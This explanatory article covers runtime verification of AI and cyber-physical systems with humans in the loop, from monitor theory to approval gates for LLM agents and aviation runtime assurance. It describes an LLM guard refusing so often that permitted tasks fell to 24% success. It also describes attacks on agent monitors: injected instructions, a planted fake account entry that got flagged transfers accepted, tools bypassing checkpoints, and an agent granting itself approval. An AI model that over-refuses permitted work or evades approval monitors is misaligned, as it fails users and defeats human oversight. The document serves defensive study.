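# Runtime verification of AI systems with human operators in the loop

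## How runtime verification works and what a person can do in it

Runtime verification is a method of checking a computer system while it runs. A program called a monitor receives a record of the system's behaviour, event by event, and compares it with a rule that someone wrote in advance. If the behaviour breaks the rule, the monitor raises an alarm. If the behaviour so far guarantees that the rule will hold, the monitor can confirm that too. The name comes from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work took place at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu worked on software for spacecraft and rovers. Engineers now also use the method in aviation, partly automated cars and distributed computer networks.

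Many of these systems need a person to complete the check. For example, a pilot has to react to a warning, or an office worker has to approve what a software agent is about to do. Such a person is a human verifier, someone whose answer, approval or intervention the running system relies on for safety. Anything the designers promise about the whole system then depends on the person doing their part, which makes it a conditional guarantee. The mathematics of monitors is fairly well developed, but the condition about the person is much harder to make precise.

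### Checking before and during operation

Testing and proof are the older ways to check a system. A tester runs the system on a finite set of chosen inputs and checks the outputs. Proof before deployment often means model checking, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the system to establish whether every execution the model allows obeys the rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) explain in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that runtime verification checks only whether the execution actually taking place is permitted. This is far easier to compute than checking all executions, whose number tends to grow very rapidly with the size of the system. Runtime verification also needs no model, so it works on a black box.

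Runtime verification checks a system's behavior only on the inputs it receives. Like passing a set of tests, a clean record doesn't prove that the system will handle a new input correctly. But runtime verification doesn't require anyone to think up inputs, because the system's real use supplies them.

That saving matters most for AI components. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out that a neural network's test results apply only to data similar to the data it was trained and tested on. They cite work on software that finds polyps in medical images, where a different clinic or different lighting significantly reduced the detection rate. More testing helps only to a point, because generating test images that represent everything a clinic might produce would require an accurate model of that variety. They consider building such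 a model as hard as training a network that never fails to generalise.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) makes a related case for large language models. Their outputs vary from run to run, their developers keep updating them, and nobody can verify their internal reasoning before deployment. But a monitor can check their observable behaviour. For example, it can establish that a command deletes a file outside the permitted folder without any account of why the model issued it. This is a vision paper and reports no experiments, but this part of its argument hardly needs any.

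A program can use the record to check the rule "the command touches only this folder", but not the rule "the diagnosis is correct". For rules of the second kind, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues have the monitor track a surrogate, such as a score for how unfamiliar the input looks. Because the monitor's output then describes only the surrogate, they recommend testing the monitors too.

### A small monitor, step by step

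A trace is the time-ordered record of events or signal values that a running system produces. The theory treats a complete trace as infinite because many systems run indefinitely. A property is a precise statement that each complete trace either satisfies or violates. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports a verdict on the property. At any moment, the monitor has only a finite beginning of the trace, called a prefix.

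Researchers commonly write properties in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The logic speaks of infinite traces, so Bauer and colleagues had to define what a monitor should report after a mere prefix. They chose three values:

- satisfied, if every possible continuation of the prefix satisfies the property;
- violated, if no possible continuation satisfies it;
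- undecided, in all other cases.

For example, a service that handles requests in sessions might have the rule that it must answer every request before the next one arrives. A session that closes with an unanswered request also violates the rule, and events after the close don't count. Only three kinds of event are relevant (request, answer and close), and a monitor with four states is enough to check the rule. The table gives the state that follows each event.

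| Current state | Verdict | After "request" | After "answer" | After "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | undecided | Waiting | Idle | Done |
| Waiting | undecided | Broken | Idle | Broken |
| Done | satisfied | Done | Done | Done |
| Broken | violated | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The monitor starts in Idle. If the trace begins with a request, the monitor moves to Waiting, and the verdict is undecided because either an answer or a second request may come next. When an answer arrives, the monitor returns to Idle, and the verdict is still undecided. Another request moves it to Waiting again. If the next two events are an answer and a close, the monitor ends in Done with the verdict satisfied and can stop reading. If the next event is instead a third request, the monitor moves to Broken immediately. The violated verdict is permanent because no later answer can repair the trace.

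Without the close event, the rule would have the bare form "it is always the case that…", and a monitor could report it as violated but never as satisfied, because the next event might still break it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) uses the bare form, no second request without a grant in between, as an example of a safety property, one that a finite number of observations can always refute if it is false. Bauer and colleagues illustrate all three verdicts with the rule that no thread may start before a C++ program has finished initialising. A thread that starts too early violates the rule, finishing initialisation first satisfies it permanently, and the verdict is undecided until one of these happens.

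Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any formula of the logic into a monitor, so nobody has to draw up such tables by hand. The procedure builds one automaton for the traces that satisfy the formula and another for the traces that violate it. In each, it marks as live the states from which an accepting infinite run is still possible. The monitor runs both automata on the trace. It returns "satisfied" when the automaton for violating traces has no live state left, and "violated" when the automaton for satisfying traces has none. Bauer and colleagues prove that the output matches the definition above for every prefix, so the verdict comes at the earliest event that determines it. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, so their implementation computes parts of it only as the trace arrives.

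### Properties that no monitor can decide

Relaxing the rule to "every request is eventually answered" arguably brings it closer to what a customer wants, but makes monitoring it useless. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that any prefix of a trace could be followed by nothing but requests for ever, which would violate the rule, or by nothing but answers for ever, which would satisfy it. The verdict is therefore always undecided, however long the monitor runs.

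Adding a deadline to the rule lets a monitor detect violations. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the open-ended rule with one that requires a grant within 5 time units of each request. Once 5 units have passed without a grant, the violation is final and a monitor with a clock can report it. The paper's general result covers metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators. A monitor can detect every violation of a formula if each "until" without a time limit sits under an odd number of negations. The deadline rule meets this condition because its only operator without a time limit is "always", which is an "until" under one negation (the opposite never comes about). The open-ended rule also contains an "eventually" without a time limit, which sits under two negations, so the result does not cover it.

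Researchers disagree about which properties count as monitorable. Amjad and colleagues compare several definitions, the weakest of which requires only that some prefix settles whether the property holds. Bauer and colleagues require that a verdict remain possible after every prefix. The rule "the second event is b, or a occurs infinitely often" meets the weakest definition but not the stricter one. The monitor reports "satisfied" immediately if the second event is b, but otherwise reports "undecided" forever. An operator who takes the absence of an alarm as good news could not distinguish this permanent indecision from normal operation, which seems a good reason to prefer the stricter definition in practice.

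### Margins for physical signals

Aircraft and cars produce continuous signals such as height and speed, and for these a verdict of violated or satisfied throws away useful information. Signal temporal logic, a variant for such systems, replaces the verdict with a number that researchers call robustness and that amounts to a safety margin. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the simplest case: if a signal must stay above 3 and its value is 5, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2. For a rule with "always", the margin is the minimum over time. "Height stays above 100 m" thus has the margin

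margin = minimum over all times t of (height(t) − 100).

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 100 m and reports its height every two seconds, with readings of 140, 128, 117, 109, 112 and 125 m. The margin of the flight is the lowest reading minus 100 m, which is 9 m. Had the lowest reading been 97 m, the margin would have been −3 m. A positive margin means that the signal satisfies the rule, a negative margin means that it violates the rule, and zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes. During the flight, the minimum so far can fall but not rise, so a negative margin is final, while a positive one may still become negative.

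*RTAMT* (2025), which describes a software tool for building such monitors, explains the margin as how much the signal would have to change to flip the verdict. It cautions that with sampled data, the calculation covers only the sampled instants. In the example, an aircraft that can climb and sink at 12.5 m per second could have moved 25 m vertically between the readings of 109 and 112 m. It could therefore have dropped 11 m to 98 m and climbed back 14 m without the data showing it.

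A margin is useful because it gives warning before anything has gone wrong. If the designers set an alert at 20 m, it sounds at the third reading, when the margin is 17 m. The aircraft has just lost 11 m in two seconds, and at that rate it will reach the limit in about three seconds. Whether three seconds are enough depends on who or what has to respond. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) applies margins of this kind to physical systems with learned components, in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

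### What a correct monitor guarantees

A correct monitor guarantees only that its verdict is right for the property as written and the events as received. An accident can still happen if the property doesn't capture what its writers intended, or if the events the monitor receives don't match what happened.

The monitored property may be the wrong one. The four-state monitor above accepts any answer, including an empty message, and allows a request to stay open for a week as long as no new request arrives and the session stays open. To rule out either case, a designer would have to write that into the property. Ferrando proposes using language models to help translate plain-English requirements into formal ones, but warns that subtle flaws in the translation could undermine the monitor's guarantee.

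Events may also be missing. If the network drops an "answer", the monitor reports a violation that never happened. If it drops the second of two requests, the monitor misses a real violation. Some faults leave no trace in the record. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes by Bollig (2026), describes a system in which an internal error changes nothing that the monitor receives, so the monitor cannot distinguish faulty runs from healthy ones, however it is designed.

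Several papers adapt the verdicts to such gaps. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for a monitor that receives only part of the trace, including one for when no continuation can settle whether the property holds. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) deals with messages that arrive in the wrong order. In *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, Leucker (2025) considers programs whose parts run in parallel, so that the order of some events depends only on scheduling, and constructs a monitor that gives the same verdict for every order that could equally well have occurred. These methods make the verdicts reflect missing information more accurately, but they do not recover the missing events.

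The verdict may also come too late. In another of Bollig's examples, a visible signal eventually follows every error, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. The monitor detects every error, but there is no limit on how long it may take. Even the earliest possible verdict of "violated" comes after the violation has happened. Bauer and colleagues state that runtime verification, strictly speaking, only detects violations. Anything that prevents harm is an addition to it. One addition is enforcement, in which the system blocks or changes an action so that the property still holds, as some monitors for AI agents do. Another is runtime assurance, in which the system switches to a simpler, trusted controller before it crosses a limit.

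### Four places for a person

Rueß (2022) observes in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that established safety engineering usually relies on a human operator as the ultimate fallback, as current airplane autopilots do. But a "human in the loop" can have quite different jobs, and the assumption behind the guarantee depends on the job.

A person can answer a question that the monitor cannot settle. For example, a company may have a rule that no e-mail containing a customer's medical details may leave the company. Software can detect the e-mail but may not be able to tell whether a given sentence counts as a medical detail, so the system passes the decision to a compliance officer, a step called escalation. The officer's reply is added to the trace as an event, and the monitor treats it as fact, so a wrong reply produces a wrong verdict even when the monitor works correctly.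 A person can supply a missing fact about the present but cannot settle a verdict that depends on future events.

When a person has to approve an action, the system holds it back until they consent, so the judgement comes before any harm. The approver's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions they let through, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions they stop. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other. For example, someone who approves everything has a false-alarm rate of zero but a miss rate of 100%.

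When a person acts on an alert, the process is already under way, so the guarantee has to assume a specific response time, measured from the warning to effective action. In the aircraft example, a pilot who responds correctly preserves the margin if the response takes two seconds, but not if it takes five.

Finally, the system can monitor the person. A car can record steering movements and the direction of the driver's gaze, and a monitor can check a rule such as "after a warning, the driver's hands are on the wheel within four seconds". Rules about people need a specific time limit too, because a monitor can never establish that a driver has broken a rule to respond "eventually". Such a monitor also has the surrogate problem, since hands on the wheel and eyes on the road are only signs of attention. The driver may well also be the person who acts on the alerts, so these jobs often overlap.

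*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous online survey that ran from April to June 2019. Thirty-four people answered a question about how developers handled violations and errors in the autonomous parts of their systems, and they could choose more than one response. The most common response was notifying a human operator (30%), followed by handing control to the operator (20%) and autonomous action (16%). Only 3% concerned taking control away from the operator.

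The paper describes these figures as percentages of respondents, but they are more likely shares of all the choices made, because people could choose more than one option and the figures still add up to about 100%. If so, half of the choices were to send the problem to a person. The sample is small and leans towards the space industry, and only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so it is weak evidence about AI agents today. It does suggest that alerting somebody was the default well before such agents existed.

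### The combined miss rate

How safe is a monitor together with the person who acts on its alerts? Elementary probability gives a first answer. Let d be the monitor's detection rate, the share of dangerous cases in which it raises an alert. Let h be the share of those alerts on which the person acts effectively, and u the share of dangerous cases that the person catches unprompted when there is no alert. A dangerous case gets through in one of two ways: either the monitor misses it and so does the person, or the monitor detects it and the person fails to act. The combined miss rate is therefore

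(1 − d)(1 − u) + d(1 − h).

If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous cases, and a person acts effectively on 80% of alerts and catches 30% of the cases the monitor misses, the share of dangerous cases that get through is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25. That is a quarter of the dangerous cases, although the monitor misses only a tenth. Most of the cases that get through do so after a correct alert. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

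| Case | d | h | u | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 25% |
| Better monitor | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 20.5% |
| Better response to alerts | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 11.5% |
| Person stops looking unprompted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 27% |

Cutting the monitor's misses by a factor of ten barely helps in this example. Even with a perfect monitor, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 1 − h, or 20%, as long as the person does better with an alert than without one. A team that can improve only one thing should probably focus on what happens after an alert.

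The formula leaves out harmless cases, but they can change h. If 10 cases in 10,000 are dangerous and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 2%, it will raise about 200 false alerts and 9 true ones, so about one alert in 23 is real. A value of h measured in a drill where every alert was real may be far too high for someone working under those conditions.

The formula can also give a wrong result, because it is exact only if u is the person's success rate on cases the monitor missed and h is their success rate on cases it flagged. In practice, someone is likely to measure the person on a general mix of cases and use that rate instead. Suppose a reviewer looks at everything and catches 80% of dangerous cases, while a monitor detects 90% and its alerts always stop the action (h = 1). Multiplying the two miss rates gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. But if the reviewer's misses include all of the monitor's,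 u is zero and the true miss rate is 10%, five times as high.

The person and the monitor can plausibly miss the same failures. A person who watches the same camera picture as the software misses the same pedestrian in fog, and an approver who reads a log with an event missing is no more likely than the monitor to notice the gap. The remedy is to measure how well the person does on cases the monitor missed. These cases are rare by design, so a good estimate of u requires either a long period of data collection or a deliberate test with planted failures.

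## A monitor that requires approval before an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that can send an e-mail, pay an invoice or delete a folder. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the call. Some calls are irreversible, so many designers want a person to approve them first. Each call has a name, arguments and a time, so an agent's calls form a trace. A monitor can check a rule about approvals on this trace as it would any other property. The example rule in this section is that every irreversible action on an object needs an approval for that object within the preceding 30 minutes.

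*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares two ways to check whether an agent kept a rule. In the simpler one, a second language model reads the log and judges. These judges became less accurate as the relevant events lay further apart and as the number of rules and kinds of event grew. In the other, a language model only labels the events, for example by recognising that a message authorises a payment, and a formal monitor reasons about their order. The second method worked better, and even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole log.

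### The rule as a formula

The four-state monitor in the previous section cannot check this rule, because it has no way to tell one folder from another. Metric first-order temporal logic can refer to individual objects and to elapsed time. For an agent that deletes folders, the rule is

□ ∀o (delete(o) → ⧫[0,30] approve(o)).

- □ means "always": the rest must hold at every moment of the trace.
- ∀o means "for every object o". Because the same o appears in both halves, an approval counts only for the folder it names. This is the first-order part.
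- → means "implies", so the rule demands nothing at moments without a deletion.
- ⧫ means "once": what follows was true at some moment in the past, or is true now.
- [0,30] restricts "once" to the last 30 minutes, which is the metric part.

Apart from "always", the formula refers only to the present and past, so a monitor can determine with finality whether each deletion follows the rule as soon as the agent proposes it. MonPoly, a monitoring tool that David Basin and colleagues presented in 2011, takes the rule in negated form, delete(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,30] approve(o), and reports each folder and time that satisfy this formula.

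The length of the approval window is a judgement about the work and can't be derived from the logic. A short window reduces the chance that someone adds new files to a folder between the approval and the agent's action, but it also means more requests for the approver.

### A trace with a stale and a mismatched approval

The monitor needs little memory. For each folder, it stores only the time of the latest approval, which it discards after 30 minutes. The table shows a trace of eight events.

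| Minute | Event | Approvals in memory | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | A at 0 | nothing to check |
| 12 | delete(A) | A at 0 | allowed, approval is 12 minutes old |
| 20 | approve(B) | A at 0, B at 20 | nothing to check |
| 65 | delete(B) | none | violation, approval is 45 minutes old |
| 70 | approve(C) | C at 70 | nothing to check |
| 72 | delete(D) | C at 70 | violation, approval is for another folder |
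| 75 | approve(B) | C at 70, B at 75 | nothing to check |
| 80 | delete(B) | C at 70, B at 75 | allowed, approval is 5 minutes old |

At minute 65 the memory is empty, so this monitor cannot distinguish an expired approval from one that was never given. A system that has to record why an action was refused would need to keep old approvals for longer.

Under this formula, one approval also covers any number of deletions of A for half an hour, including the deletion of a new folder with the same name. The formula's writer may not have wanted this. To make approvals single-use, the designer would have to add the condition that o has not been deleted since the approval.

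A monitor without a clock would allow the deletion at minute 65, because an approval for B did occur. The basic version of DejaVu, another first-order monitor, has this limitation, although a timed extension exists. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) compared DejaVu with MonPoly on simulated medical-evacuation missions. MonPoly reported all six violations of temporal rules, and DejaVu reported five. DejaVu missed the case in which every clearance was in place but the aircraft had launched too late for an urgent casualty.

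### What a monitor can block and what it cannot force

To enforce the rule, the software holds each deletion until the monitor has checked it, and drops the call if it would violate the rule. Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only halt a program at its first forbidden action can enforce only safety properties. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later analysed stronger monitors, which can also suppress a single action and let the program continue, or insert an action of their own.

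The approval rule is a safety property, which means that every violation has a bad prefix, a beginning of the trace that breaks the rule however the trace continues. The last event of that prefix is a deletion, which the software can refuse.

Rules that require something to happen are harder to enforce. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give the example of an agent that must send a confirmation after each refund. As with any open-ended "eventually" rule, the verdict stays undecided for as long as the session lasts. Their system, ContrAgent, can remind the agent and can record a failure when the session ends. Software could perhaps send a standard confirmation e-mail itself, but it cannot supply a careful review by a person. Adding a deadline doesn't make such a rule enforceable either. If a review is required within an hour, the end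 of the hour completes the bad prefix, and no monitor can block that.

The approval rule avoids the problem by making human approval a precondition for the action. Nobody is required to review a request to delete a folder, but the agent can't delete it until someone approves. The rule works only where waiting is safe, so it usually suits deleting a folder but rarely suits steering a car.

A monitor with precise rules can block forbidden actions without preventing much permitted work. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks with written procedures. On tasks that the procedures forbade, the agent behaved correctly 32% of the time without ContrAgent and 98% with it. Success on permitted tasks went from 91% to 90%. A second language model acting as guard also reached 98% on the forbidden tasks, but it refused so often that success on the permitted ones fell to 24%.

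Ferrando (2026) proves in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that blocking keeps every completed action within the rule if four conditions hold:

- every action passes through a checkpoint that can hold it;
- the system checks and releases actions one at a time, so that the monitor's record of the past is up to date;
- the monitor rejects every action that would break the rule;
- a rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, really does stop the action.

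The first condition is easy to get wrong. In the evacuation study, Kekatos and colleagues found that three of the five tools that could place a casualty record bypassed the check on where records may go. An agent could have copied a record to a forbidden location without breaking any rule the monitor was checking at that point.

Ferrando also separates attempts from completed actions. Once the four-state monitor enters its Broken state, it never leaves, so a gate built on it would refuse everything after a single bad request. A gate should check whether the current request is allowed given what has actually happened. This is why the deletion of B succeeds at minute 80 although the same request failed at minute 65.

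### Approval rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such rules detect attacks, mainly using logs from two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one by one but end in a harmful step. The researchers converted the logs into events and checked them against five rules, without running any agents themselves. The rules have no time windows and require approval before an agent deletes data, switches off a protection, moves money, sends data out or changes a device's settings.

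On the AgentDojo runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). In 1,012 of these, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in the other 342 only at that call. The rules also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 29.3%. On STAC, MonPoly flagged the harmful final step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%). DejaVu and a formally verified version of MonPoly flagged the same 347, so a bug in the monitoring software probably did not cause the misses. The other 136 chains end in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as a calendar change. STAC has no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

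None of AgentDojo's 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so a rule that payments need approval flags every payment. In the banking tasks, this produced a detection rate of 97.4% and a false-alarm rate of 79.2%. The monitor was correct under the rule to flag the harmless payments too, since nobody had approved them. But these rates are weak evidence of how well an approval monitor would separate good actions from bad ones in a system where people do give approvals.

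Better logging alone would not fix this. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so they have no chance to approve anything later. STAC has longer conversations, but the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues found that the user explicitly permitted a change beforehand in 1,039 of 1,980 conversations (52.5%) in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations without attacks.

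Neither attack benchmark records times, so the researchers wrote their own short logs to test time windows. In one of them, consent to a data export is valid for 24 hours. MonPoly allows an export 12 hours after the consent, reports one at hour 48 as a violation, and allows one at hour 60 because consent was renewed at hour 50. This test shows that MonPoly handles such rules correctly, but it doesn't measure how often agents break them.

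Converting logs into events also introduced errors. An early version treated any tool name containing the letters "ack" as an approval, which matched unrelated tools in the Slack tasks. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Mislabelled approvals are particularly bad because they prevent the monitor from flagging unapproved actions.

An attacker may also be able to keep the monitor from raising an alarm. For bank transfers, the researchers tried a narrower rule that flags only payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. It cut the false-alarm rate from 44% to 24%, though on only 25 harmless runs, and lowered detection from 79.2% to 70%. When they then planted a single line, formatted like an account entry, in the text the agent reads, the monitor accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. The attack stopped working, with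 no loss of detection, once the monitor trusted a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made.

### Missing and stale approvals in a running agent

Ferrando tested approvals in a working incident-response agent built with LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows. The agent collects diagnostics on a faulty system, saves a checkpoint, applies a destructive repair and sends a report to an outside party. Reelay, an existing temporal monitor, checks that an approval occurred at most six steps before the repair and a checkpoint at most three steps before it. Reelay also blocks reports that the application has labelled as secret. A second monitor, an ordinary program, inspects the report's destination and text.

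The main experiment used seven scripted sequences with 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. Without monitors, all six went through. When used alone, Reelay stopped a repair that had no approval and one whose approval was seven steps old. It missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report that the application had labelled as harmless. The report monitor, when used alone, stopped every unsafe report but missed both unsafe repairs. Together, the two monitors stopped all six unsafe requests. None of the setups blocked any of the 28 safe requests.

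The step counter advances once for every tool request that the system holds and once for every call that finishes, so six steps is not a fixed length of time. An approval does not age while the agent sits idle overnight, but a burst of quick diagnostics can make it stale within seconds. Ferrando notes that measuring freshness in clock time would need a monitor that reads timestamps.

In a further experiment, someone approved incident A, and the agent then tried to send a report about incident B. The monitor blocked the report when the trace included the incident's identifier, but let it through when Ferrando removed the identifier. In another variant, the monitor received the reporting requests but not the approvals, and it blocked both legitimate reports. The monitor did not accept an agent's own statement that it had approval in any variant, which seems the only sensible policy.

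All these requests came from scripts, so the results show that the parts work together, but they don't measure how safe the system would be in use. Ferrando also ran the agent four times with a small language model choosing the actions. The monitor blocked the action with no approval and the one with a stale approval, as intended, but four runs are far too few to estimate a rate.

### Agent-C and full conformance

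*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which intervenes while the model is still producing a tool call. Before releasing the call, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The solver checks whether the trace, with this call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies the rules. If it could not, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. After too many failed attempts, the agent receives an error message. The researchers prove that every call Agent-C releases keeps the trace compliant.

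The monitor was tested on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, using the benchmark's own policies. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, alone | Conformance, with Agent-C | Utility, alone | Utility, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
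| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks for each setting in which the user pursues a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of the retail tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

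Full conformance means only that the agent followed the written rules. An agent that never called a tool would break no rule about what must come before a call, so the utility figures matter as much as conformance. On the airline tasks, all three models still failed more than half the time. The proof for whole sessions also covers only those that end normally. A session can end in an error state with a required follow-up still pending, because Agent-C, like other monitors, cannot force the follow-up to happen.

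The rule requires the agent to call a tool named action_confirmed, with the name of the action and the order number, before it cancels an order. An approval for one order therefore can't be used to cancel another. But the rule has no time limit, so an approval from early in a long conversation never expires. The tool is meant to record the customer's approval, but the agent makes the call itself, and the rule does not check that the customer approved.

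This risk arose in the evacuation study by Kekatos and colleagues, where the agent had access to the tool that grants authority to release records. It could grant itself the authority and then release a record without violating the temporal rule. The researchers responded by recording who issued each approval and counting only those from someone other than the agent. In the folder example, the right-hand side of the rule would become ⧫[0,30] ∃p (approve(p, o) ∧ p ≠ agent), which means that some p other than the agent approved o within the last 30 minutes.

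### What an approval event leaves out

With this repair and a trustworthy log, the monitor can prove that someone other than the agent approved the deletion of folder B, by name, within the last half hour, but not that this person understood what the deletion would destroy.

The monitor cannot distinguish histories that look identical in its trace, even with a better logic. Suppose one approver opens folder B, finds last year's invoices, checks that a copy exists and then approves, while another approves without opening anything. In both cases, the trace records the event approve(B) at minute 75.

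A designer can add events to the trace, such as when the request appeared on the screen, and have the monitor reject any approval that took less than ten seconds. This would catch the fastest clicks, but people can leave a window open without reading it, so the time taken is only a proxy for attention.

When a gate holds every irreversible action for approval, the combined miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that people approve. Measuring that share requires studies of people answering such requests.

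## Aircraft collision avoidance: advising the pilot or overriding the pilot

A monitor can't pause an aircraft's dive towards a hillside to wait for approval, so it has to either warn the pilot early enough or take over the controls. Aviation has long used both approaches. The ground-avoidance system on the F-16 fighter flies the aircraft itself, while the collision-avoidance system on airliners gives the crew an instruction and leaves them to fly.

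### The Simplex architecture

Many automatic takeovers follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An untrusted controller, which may be very capable, normally runs the system. When necessary, a monitor switches to a simpler backup that engineers can verify thoroughly. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as combining the safety of the backup with the features of the untrusted controller.

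Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, a checker examines the result, and a slow but proven program sorts the list again if the result fails the check. The final output is correct no matter who or what does the first sort, and Sha noted that even a person could do it.

A bad sort does no harm until someone uses it, but nobody can undo a crash. In a physical system, the monitor therefore has to switch while the backup can still recover. For example, suppose that an untrusted autopilot flies a jet that must stay above a certain floor, and that the backup can only pull up. Let h be the height above the floor, v the rate of descent, τ the delay before the backup takes effect and a the upward acceleration it then produces. The jet loses vτ of height during the delay and v²/(2a) while the backup stops the descent. Recovery is possible as long as

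h ≥ vτ + v²/(2a).

A monitor that waited for this condition to fail would switch too late. It also has to allow for the worst the autopilot could do before the next check. If checks come every Δ seconds and the autopilot can steepen the dive with acceleration b, the rate of descent could reach v′ = v + bΔ by the next check, and the jet could lose vΔ + bΔ²/2 on the way. The monitor must therefore switch as soon as

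h < vΔ + bΔ²/2 + v′τ + v′²/(2a).

If the jet is descending at 50 m/s, a and b are both 10 m/s², the delay is 0.5 s and the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the jet could lose 5 m before the next check, 25.5 m during the delay and 130 m during the pull-up. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at about 161 m above the floor. If a check passes, the backup can still recover at the next one, whatever the autopilot does in between. Repeating this argument for each check shows that the jet stays above the floor for the whole flight, provided that it starts in a recoverable state and the figures for the backup are right.

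If the backup were a pilot who needs 5 s to react and then pulls up equally hard, the threshold would rise to about 390 m. A pilot who dives at this rate and routinely levels off with 200 m to spare would never trigger the automatic system but would get a warning on every dive.

### A standard for learned controllers

The standards body ASTM turned this design into an aviation standard, F3269, first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the revision. The standard calls the untrusted part a "complex function" and the backup a "recovery function". The manufacturer doesn't have to prove the complex function correct, but the monitor, the switch and the backup must each meet the level of assurance that its job requires.

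The complex function can be a neural network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) uses the term this way, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists deep neural networks and reinforcement learning among its keywords.

Designers also have to establish coverage, which means that at every operating point of the complex function, such as each speed it may fly at, some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation there. This stops a manufacturer from relying on a backup that works only in easy conditions.

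Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a software backup intervenes. As a further backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly. In another of their examples, a human safety pilot is the catch-all backup for an experimental aircraft with a neural network in its controller.

It is hard to treat a pilot as the "assured" backup the draft requires, because the draft defines assurance as evidence about hardware and software items. A manufacturer can test how quickly a backup program responds and then keep that version unchanged, but a pilot's response varies with fatigue, workload and what else is happening in the cockpit.

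### Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that crashing an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and a warning cannot help them while they are unconscious. They can also lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate on a target for too long.

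The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. The revised ASTM standard includes it as an example of runtime assurance, although the untrusted controller in this case is the pilot.

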